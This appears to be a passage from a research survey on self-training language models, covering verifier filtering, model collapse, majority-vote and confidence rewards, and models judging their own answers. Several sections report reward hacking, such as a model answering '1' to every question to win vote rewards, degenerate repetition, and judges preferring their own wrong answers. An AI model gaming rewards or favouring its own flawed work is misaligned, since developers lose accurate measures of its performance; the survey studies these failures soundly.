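A verifier that is twice as far from the truth as the model still reduces the error in the first round, because the model's random errors shrink faster than its bias grows. By the third round, the model is worse than when it started, which a developer who tested only one round would miss. A verifier closer to the truth than the model leaves a lasting improvement, even though it is also inaccurate.

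In the theorem by Yi and colleagues, the size of the pull can vary, but each round still shrinks the distance to the verifier's belief by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If θ̂ᵏ is the model after round k, there is a number ρ below 1 such that

E‖θ̂ᵏ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ̂⁰ − θc‖² + sampling noise

If the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to θc. The true coefficients θ* don't appear in the formula. Stricter filtering changes how fast the model converges but not the value it converges to. Even a perfect verifier needs many rounds, because a single filtered batch, even one of unlimited size, moves the model only part of the way to θc.

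Yi and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 of them. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a second network estimated how likely each one was to be real, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. Choosing separately for each digit kept the easiest digits from making up most of the training set.

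Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, and a lower score is better. With the strongest verifier, the best FID was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. But the strongest verifier had itself trained on 60,000 real images, so the experiment shows that accept-or-reject decisions can pass much of a verifier's knowledge to a generator, but not that 500 real images are enough. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline. The verifier was a trained network, so its check was external but not grounded.

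For text, Yi and colleagues used XSUM, another set of news articles with human summaries, and SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on an eighth of the training set, then ran 15 rounds in which it summarised the articles and trained on some of its own summaries. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. The filtered model's test score rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the unfiltered model's score fluctuated around its starting value.

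This check is grounded in human summaries of the whole training set, eight times as many as the model had seen directly. The filter and the test also used the same measure, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the vocabulary of the human summaries rather than from describing the articles better.

### Why strict checks and cautious answers can backfire

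A verifier with access to the true values can still be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear model with d coefficients that is fitted to n real examples and then generates m synthetic ones. The model adds random noise of size σ̃ to its answers, much as a language model samples its words. The verifier accepts an answer if it is within δ of the true value, so a smaller δ means a stricter check.

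Strictness causes trouble in their theory when training updates only s of the coefficients and freezes the others, as many cheap fine-tuning methods do. When the added noise is larger than the model's initial error and the threshold is smaller than that error, the variance from training on synthetic data has two parts, which are proportional to

sσ̃δ/m and sσ̃(d − s)/(mnδ)

The term with δ in the numerator comes from the noise left in the accepted answers, and a stricter check reduces it. The term with δ in the denominator comes from errors in the frozen coefficients. The updated coefficients have to compensate for these errors, which differ from example to example and so act like extra noise. A stricter check leaves fewer examples to average this noise over, so this term grows. The two terms balance when δ is about √((d − s)/n), and a check stricter than that makes the total worse. If training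 updates every coefficient, d − s is zero and this tradeoff disappears.

A model that answers with too little randomness learns little from its accepted answers. If it always gives its best guess, a strict verifier accepts the guess only on questions where the model is already nearly right. With some added noise, a few answers to the other questions land close to the truth by chance, and the verifier keeps them. In the pencil example, a model that always wrote its most common answer, 389, would never produce an answer worth keeping.

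In the theory for full fine-tuning, the error inherited from the original model shrinks by a factor of order (δ/σ̃)⁴ when δ is small compared with σ̃. Too much noise also hurts, because few answers pass the check and the small sample increases the sampling error. Sheen and Zhou therefore find that an intermediate amount of noise works best. When they repeat full fine-tuning under these conditions, the inherited error keeps shrinking geometrically, but some sampling error remains if the batches stay the same size.

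Another test of the theory used real data and a linear model that predicts how similar people consider two sentences, on a scale from zero to five. The model started from 2,048 human-rated pairs and generated 32,000 noisy ratings for other pairs, and the verifier accepted those within δ of the human rating. Error was lowest when both the threshold δ and the noise level were intermediate.

The noise result fits the theory well, but the strictness result fits only partly. An intermediate threshold was best for both full and partial fine-tuning, although the theory predicts the conflict only for partial fine-tuning. Sheen and Zhou suggest that noise in the human ratings may have affected the result, because the verifier treated the ratings as exact. When they fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight threshold gave the lowest error, which suggests that strict checking hurt mainly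 by leaving too little data.

### Questions the model cannot yet answer

A filter cannot select a correct answer that the model never writes. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an outside source for questions the model fails to answer correctly. In each round, the model writes k answers to every question, and a perfect check keeps a correct one if there is one. The outside source answers the remaining questions, and its answers go into the training data unchecked. The source can be wrong most of the time, as long as it gets at least a share β of these questions right.

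Most of the outside answers may be wrong, but their influence doesn't build up enough to spoil the result. The method gives the outside answers the same total weight, α, in every round. As fewer questions remain unsolved, each answer gets a larger share of that weight, so a new correct answer can outweigh older wrong ones. The model then sometimes writes the correct answer, which passes the check and enters the training data as a verified example.

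Amin and colleagues prove that the final model answers at least a share 1 − ε of the training questions correctly, with high probability, if the number of rounds T and the number of answers k satisfy

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

k ≥ (2 log T + log |P|)/β

where |P| is the number of questions. With 7,000 questions, an outside source that is right 10% of the time and a target of 95% accuracy, setting α = ε = 0.05 gives 58 rounds with 170 answers per question. These numbers are large but not absurd.

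The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the check never makes a mistake and that training exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in the data. It also requires that the source still answer correctly at least a share β of the time as the remaining questions get harder, which may be unrealistic for people who can solve only the easy ones. Amin and colleagues argue that people could maintain this rate by fixing the improving model's nearly correct answers. The theory covers only the training questions, not new ones.

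They tested the method on Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, using school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programming tasks (MBPP). The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after five rounds, except for the starting model and the model trained once on human solutions:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
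| Human-written solutions | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| The model's answers, no check | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| The model's correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to random questions | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Correct answers plus outside answers to failed questions | 44.6 | 32.8 |

The check makes the largest difference. On mathematics, training on unfiltered answers lowered the score by 6.6 points, while keeping only the correct answers raised it by 15.2, matching the gain from training on human solutions. Adding outside answers to the failed questions raised the score another 7.5 points. On the programming test, the filtered versions scored too close together to rank, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

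The "outside" answers in these experiments actually came from the original Gemma 2. Amin and colleagues simulated an outside source by drawing more answers from that model and using the answer key or program tests to sort right from wrong. For each question in the runs shown here, the simulated source returned all the correct answers it found, or a random wrong one if it found none. On mathematics, it drew 56,000 answers per round, as many as the main loop, so these runs had about twice as many answers to choose from. The extra gain is evidence that sampling more answers and concentrating on difficult questions helps when there is a grounded check, but the experiments don't test whether mostly wrong answers from a person or another model would help.

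## Agreement and confidence as the reward

Majority votes and confidence scores are ungrounded checks, but several research groups have used them as rewards in reinforcement learning and reported gains close to those from training with an answer key. This training needs only questions, so in principle it could continue on problems that nobody can solve yet.

### How the rewards work

Majority-vote training changes only the reward step of RLVR. The model writes N rollouts for a question, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Each rollout then earns

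r(x, y) = 1 if its final answer matches the most frequent one, and 0 otherwise

The model takes one training step on these rewards and then writes new rollouts, so the label can change during training. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) and Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) both use this reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced SRT.

Confidence rewards don't require any counting. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the reward measures how concentrated those probabilities are. One version rewards low entropy:

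r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ H(πₜ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the rollout, πₜ is the model's distribution over the token at position t, and H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Another version, self-certainty, rewards distance from the uniform distribution U, which treats all tokens as equally likely:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With only two possible tokens, an even split scores −0.69 on the entropy reward and 0 on self-certainty, while a 90–10 split scores −0.33 and 0.51. The scores are the same whichever token gets the 90%.

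### Why they sharpen

Training on these rewards tends to produce sharpening, which means that probability moves onto answers the model already favoured. He and colleagues derive this from a standard objective that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The penalty discourages large changes, and a smaller β permits larger ones. For a fixed reward, the best policy is

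π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the weight of every rewarded answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling.

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right one with 0.4 and a third answer with 0.1. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or 7.39. If the most probable answer wins the vote, the wrong answer's weight rises to 3.69 and the total to 4.19, so its new probability is 0.88. An answer key would instead apply the same multiplier to the right answer.

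| Answer | Before | Vote reward | Log-probability reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, most common | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Third answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The log-probability reward measures confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the rollout. For one-token answers and β = 0.5, it cubes each probability before rescaling. It shifts the model in the same direction as the vote, but less strongly.

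Repeating the vote update raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.98 and then to 0.998. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes real progress. If each round reaches the optimum, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) per round. Ordinary training takes only one step per round. If that step covers a share η of the distance to the optimum, the factor is 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), so convergence is slower but still geometric.

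In a test on four mathematics problems with 1,024 rollouts each, the most common answer began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. That answer stayed the most common throughout, and after 50 steps it had at least 98.5%. The main experiments used eight rollouts, which makes the vote much noisier. With eight rollouts, the right answer in the example above would win outright about 30% of the time, so some updates would push the model the right way by luck.

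He et al. also trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using the log-probability reward. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong while the model grew more confident. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The theorem covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a proof for rewards based on probability or entropy. They say self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because an improbable answer can also come from concentrated distributions. Their claim that all such methods converge towards sharpening therefore rests partly on experiments.

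Sharpening improves a model when the most common answer is right. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong ones have 0.1 each, a reliable vote picks the right answer, and training can raise accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100%. Overall accuracy would approach the share of questions that the starting model's vote gets right. Shafayat and colleagues find on their three test sets that this share is higher than the accuracy of a single answer. They call the difference a generation-verification gap, meaning that the model is better at picking out right answers, here by voting, than at producing them.

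Strictly, the theorem predicts that accuracy on the training questions will level off at the accuracy of the starting vote, not collapse. Accuracy can fall far below that level only if the majority answers change during training or if learning on some questions damages the answers to others.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 rollouts per question and tested it on three sets of competition problems. They trained it separately on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 older AIME competition problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. At its peak, vote training roughly doubled the model's starting score with each training set. When the model was trained on MATH or AIME, vote training did about as well as training with the correct answers.

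On DAPO, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with the answer key eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Training with the key kept improving the model. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and then gave 1 as the answer to every question. This earns the highest possible vote reward because identical answers always agree, and it is hard to train away because identical rewards give no training signal. The constant answer must have replaced many of the original majority answers, so the model did more than sharpen its answer to each question, and the theorem's assumption of a stable majority no longer holds.

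He et al. found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Training on votes at first matched or beat training on the answer key on three benchmarks. The model then began reward hacking, and the vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell.

They tried to prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. More rollouts made it collapse sooner, within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass over the data. Adding rollouts identifies the model's most common answer more precisely, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

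The KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that the penalty and the reward pull the model in opposite directions and make training oscillate. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak, since their formula still allows a multiplier of e²⁰⁰ when β is 0.005. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so the learning rate and clipping had to limit how much the model changed.

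The five rewards they compared failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole rollout made answers too short. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while 100 such tokens have 0.00003.
- The two rewards that average entropy or log-probability over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average.

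He et al. call collapse inevitable, but some of their runs didn't collapse. Training with self-certainty as the reward remained stable with every number of rollouts they tried, although it brought little improvement. In a model already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, more than 80% of the vote rewards were correct throughout training. These runs might still have collapsed with longer training.

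Results also differ between models and subjects. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems with different rewards. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, made lasting gains, and it did so in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved at first on science questions but collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged towards a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, whereas the runs by He and colleagues were stable. The two groups used different models and training problems, so the effect of self-certainty may depend on the setup.

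These failures occurred even though Rahman and colleagues had used an answer key to help choose the training problems. For each model, they kept only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. A developer without an answer key couldn't select problems this way.

Rahman and colleagues then got vote training to work for a Llama model with three billion parameters. They first continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Vote training then improved its test scores, but not when the fine-tuning data had the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning. The researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the successful run depended on grounded checks made before vote training began.

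### Small sets and test-time training

Collapse seems to require a large set of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In three repeated runs, training always collapsed with 512 problems and never with 32.

They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference is modest evidence that this explains such a sharp change in behaviour.

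Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. With few questions, the votes soon become unanimous, so the training signal disappears before the model learns to give one answer to everything. With a large set, new questions keep producing disagreement, which the model can easily remove by giving every question the same answer. The 32-problem run fits this explanation too, since its vote reward quickly approached its maximum.

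Small datasets suit test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. He et al. tried this on 40 problems from the AMC competition. Scores rose on those problems and on AIME and then stayed up, whereas training with the same reward on all of DAPO led to collapse. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse in test-time training, but its gain over a majority vote among the starting model's answers was limited, so much of the benefit was available without any training.

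The gains don't always depend on correct labels. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which it strongly favoured a wrong answer at the start, giving that answer in more than 40% of 64 samples. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all 32 problems, yet scores on AIME and AMC rose. The model may have learned something else, such as the expected answer format, much as some models improve even with random rewards.

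In a related experiment, they trained the model on single problems for which the most highly rewarded rollout was usually wrong. The model still began to solve two other problems. Those two were unusually favourable test cases, because the model's answers to them had also changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly. The experiment shows that sharpening can carry over to other problems, but not how often it helps.

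### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. propose using the number of steps before a model collapses to predict how much it will gain from training with an answer key. Their "Model Collapse Step" is the first step at which less than 1% of the vote rewards match the correct ones. By then, nearly every rollout is wrong but still earns the full reward.

He and colleagues measured this for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse generally gained more from training with an answer key, and the measure predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. To save time, they chose settings that speed up collapse. The seven tests used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs with an answer key.

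Three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195, so the measure may mainly separate weak starting models from strong ones. Larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, for example, and He and colleagues suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to wrong rewards.

The paper also presents the measure as needing no correct answers, but the measure is defined by how many of the vote's rewards match the correct rewards, which researchers can't count without an answer key. A developer without one could instead watch for a sudden jump in the vote reward, but that is a different measure and would need its own test.

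### Does preventing collapse improve the model?

Several changes make vote training more stable. Shafayat and colleagues used accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO to decide when to stop training. This worked well, but it reintroduced a grounded check. They also took majority votes from the starting model once and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable because the model could no longer change its own labels, though wrong labels were never corrected. This method reached a similar score to ordinary SRT.

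Another remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen as the problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most. The model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it scored about as well as a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. This is probably the best result in favour of ungrounded rewards, because the model improved a lot and neither the problem selection nor the reward used an answer key. But the vote reward soon settled near 0.9, leaving little to learn from, and Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still end in collapse.

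Co-Reward, which He and colleagues describe as more robust, adds a vote on a paraphrase of the question. A rollout earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original and another for matching the majority answer to the paraphrase. If an unusual phrase causes a mistake, the two votes may disagree, and the wrong answer then earns only one point. The second vote doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake both times. In the pencil problem, rewording the story wouldn't correct a model that consistently computes 17 × 24 as 398. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also still earn both points.

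Fu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) prove that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse without an outside verifier. But a model can avoid collapse without improving. The perplexity filter that Nakamura and colleagues tried on OLMo-2, for example, left the model almost unchanged.

By the odds rule, a confidence filter makes the training data more accurate only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Stability alone doesn't show that it does, so a developer still needs some known correct answers to check against.

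### Checking instead of voting

In their Countdown experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. The model judged each of its own solutions true or false, and that judgment was the reward.

Both models improved much more than with the log-probability reward. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checks, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. Meanwhile, the share of correct solutions kept rising. He et al. interpret this as resistance to reward hacking.

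The wording of the verification prompt mattered. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two prompts, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The check is still ungrounded because the model being trained judges its own answers, although He and colleagues classify it as external. It probably works better than voting because the model can check a sum more reliably than it can solve the puzzle. But a calculator can make the same check without errors, so results on Countdown are weak evidence about tasks where the model's judgement is the only check available.

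## The model as judge of its own answers

A majority vote compares only final answers. A model that judges an answer can also reread the reasoning, redo a step or compare the text with a written rule, which sometimes exposes a mistake. The check is still ungrounded, but the model can apply it to essays, advice and proofs, which have no final answer to count.

The developer can prompt the model to judge whether an answer is correct, score it from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers. The prompt can also include a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points for each. The developer can then filter answers by score, use the scores as rewards, or train on preference pairs, each made of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The model can also criticise and rewrite its own answer, and the rewritten version becomes the training example.

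### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to handle harmful requests well without human labels for harm. They started with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model replied, criticised its reply according to a written principle, and rewrote it. It made four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts, using a principle drawn at random from 16 for each revision. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

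In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices trained a preference model, a network that scores replies, and reinforcement learning used its scores as rewards. The preference model still learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. Only the first stage is strictly self-judgement, because the second uses an external judge, though that judge's check is ungrounded.

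Crowdworkers who talked to the models found the final one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison probably favoured the new method, because the workers who supplied the older labels had often rewarded evasive refusals, while those judging the final models had instructions to prefer replies that explained the objection to a request.

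The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. The instruction to remove harmful content seems to have mattered more than the accuracy of the criticism. After too much reinforcement learning, the model's replies became overly harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which suggests that the model had begun to exploit its reward.

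### Self-rewarding training

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had the model in training score its own answers, so that its judging could improve along with its writing. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote these judgements, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

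In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored every answer three times on a five-point scale, and averaged the scores. If the averages were 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.3, the answers scoring 4.3 and 2.3 would form a preference pair. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

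| Measure | After human seed data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

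Yuan and colleagues describe this as three iterations, but the first used only the seed data, so there were two rounds of self-rewarding.

The win rate doubled, but both the training judge and the benchmark's judge were language models, which may favour longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so the gain didn't depend only on GPT-4's judging. But scores fell on both tests with fixed answers, so the training probably improved how the model presented what it knew without making it more accurate. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes judging each step of a solution instead.

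Most of the improvement in judging came from the human data. The judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more. The model trained without judging examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when it used the researchers' chosen prompt, but on only 26.6% when it used a different one.

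A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), analyses a loop in which the reward is the log-probability the model gives its own answer. This reward measures the model's confidence, so the analysis doesn't explain when a written judgement is reliable.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-judgement can improve the training data only if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this difference as

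gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier g gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The first term is the average quality after filtering. In self-judgement, f and g are the same model. The measure compares the answers before any retraining, so it excludes side effects of fine-tuning such as better formatting.

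In the pencil example, two of the eight answers are correct, so J(f) is 0.25. If the judge accepts both correct answers and three of the six wrong ones, 40% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 0.15. Dividing the gap by the room for improvement, 0.75, gives a relative gap of 0.2.

The odds rule for filtering gives the gap for one question as a function of the share p of correct answers, the true-accept rate φ and the false-accept rate ψ.

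gap = p(1 − p)(φ − ψ) / (pφ + (1 − p)ψ)

The gap is zero if the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, however good the judge is.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On GSM8K and MATH, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Almost no method produced a positive gap for some of the smallest or least trained models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, even though these models solved some of the problems.

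On Natural Questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering its own answers added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

The Sudoku results were more surprising because only the largest models benefited, even though checking a completed grid is much easier in theory than solving the puzzle. On four-by-four puzzles, self-judgement raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7B model stayed at about 2%. The researchers suspect that most models had seen many examples of checked mathematics during pretraining but few of checked Sudoku grids, which would make the grids harder for them to check.

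Larger models generally made better use of their own verdicts. When models scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. In tests with separate generators and verifiers, a stronger verifier increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it, probably because its mistakes were harder to detect. However, in Feng and colleagues' summarisation experiment, choosing summaries by a stronger model's probabilities was no better than choosing at random.

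The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered GSM8K answers. Within two or three rounds, it was close to zero at every size. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, rose for small k but fell for large k. The models had become more reliable on many questions but had lost some rare correct answers, perhaps because their own filtering had wrongly rejected them. By the formula above, the gap disappears once a model answers each question either always correctly or always wrongly.

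Combining different forms of self-judgement helped somewhat. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7.

### When the judge shares the mistake

A model can often catch an occasional slip in its own work. In the pencil example, it might detect that one answer added the 9 pencils instead of subtracting them. But if it consistently computes 17 × 24 as 398, it will repeat the error when checking. It will accept the five answers of 389 and reject the two correct ones, so filtering will reduce accuracy from 25% to zero.

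Models may also favour their own text for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries to those by people or other models. GPT-4 could also distinguish its summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

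This correlation suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Summaries also have no single correct answer, so a model might prefer its own because they are better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers and programs they could test. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders. Better problem solvers were generally better judges. On the mathematics test MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right nearly 97% of the time.

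That figure is high partly because a strong model is usually right when it disagrees with a weaker one. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. This matters for self-training because the judge is supposed to reject those mistakes. Having the judge write out long reasoning before its verdict reduced the problem.

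These percentages don't apply directly to a self-training loop, where all the answers usually come from the same model. A general bias toward its own style can't favour one of those answers over another. But if the model has learned something false, it can write a wrong answer and then rate it above a correct one. Most of the models in these two experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may differ.

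### Training a model to find its own errors

To correct itself, a model must both notice an error and repair it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that noticing was the weak point in mathematical proofs. When they asked their proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof once something else had pointed out the problem.

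The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, then trained the missing skill, starting from human judgements. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. A verifier learned to predict these scores, with a reward of

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

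With this reward alone, a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and those grades were used to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its assessment to the reward raised the average quality score of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself assigned those quality scores, so they don't independently confirm the improvement.

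Finally, the verifier supplied rewards for training a proof generator. The generator wrote a proof followed by its own assessment, and the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the assessment is well argued and the format is right, the possible rewards include:

| Proof, according to the verifier | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
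| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets more reward for reporting that a proof has failed than for claiming success, and it can get the most by fixing the flaws it finds before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any reported flaws. A proof received a low score if enough analyses agreed on that score and the meta-verifier confirmed them. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received a 1. These labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgements.

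Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so this system should work better than asking a model whether its answer is right. Repeating the analysis also raises the chance of finding a real flaw. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the answer still gets a perfect score, and the next verifier trains on that score.

The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the highest human score was 90. Human experts assessed the winning proofs, so these results don't rely on the model's own assessment of them. The model used a lot of computation to achieve these results. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

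These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to judge difficult work and use its judgement to improve. Because experts provided the original labels for both the proofs and the analyses, the results aren't evidence that a model can do this from its own opinions alone. None of the experiments left out those labels, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on them.

### Rules a model can read and facts it must remember

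Rubrics bring some of this expert judgement into the prompt by spelling out what a good answer needs. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The rubric improved every judge, including these four:

| Judge | Accuracy without a rubric | Accuracy with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
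| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |

The cases targeted known weaknesses, so accuracy on ordinary answers may be higher. But even with a rubric, these judges were wrong in 16% to 25% of cases. Reinforcement learning could exploit those errors, especially if a model can earn points by adding length or a confident tone. The test also didn't measure whether training on the judges' scores would improve a model's answers.

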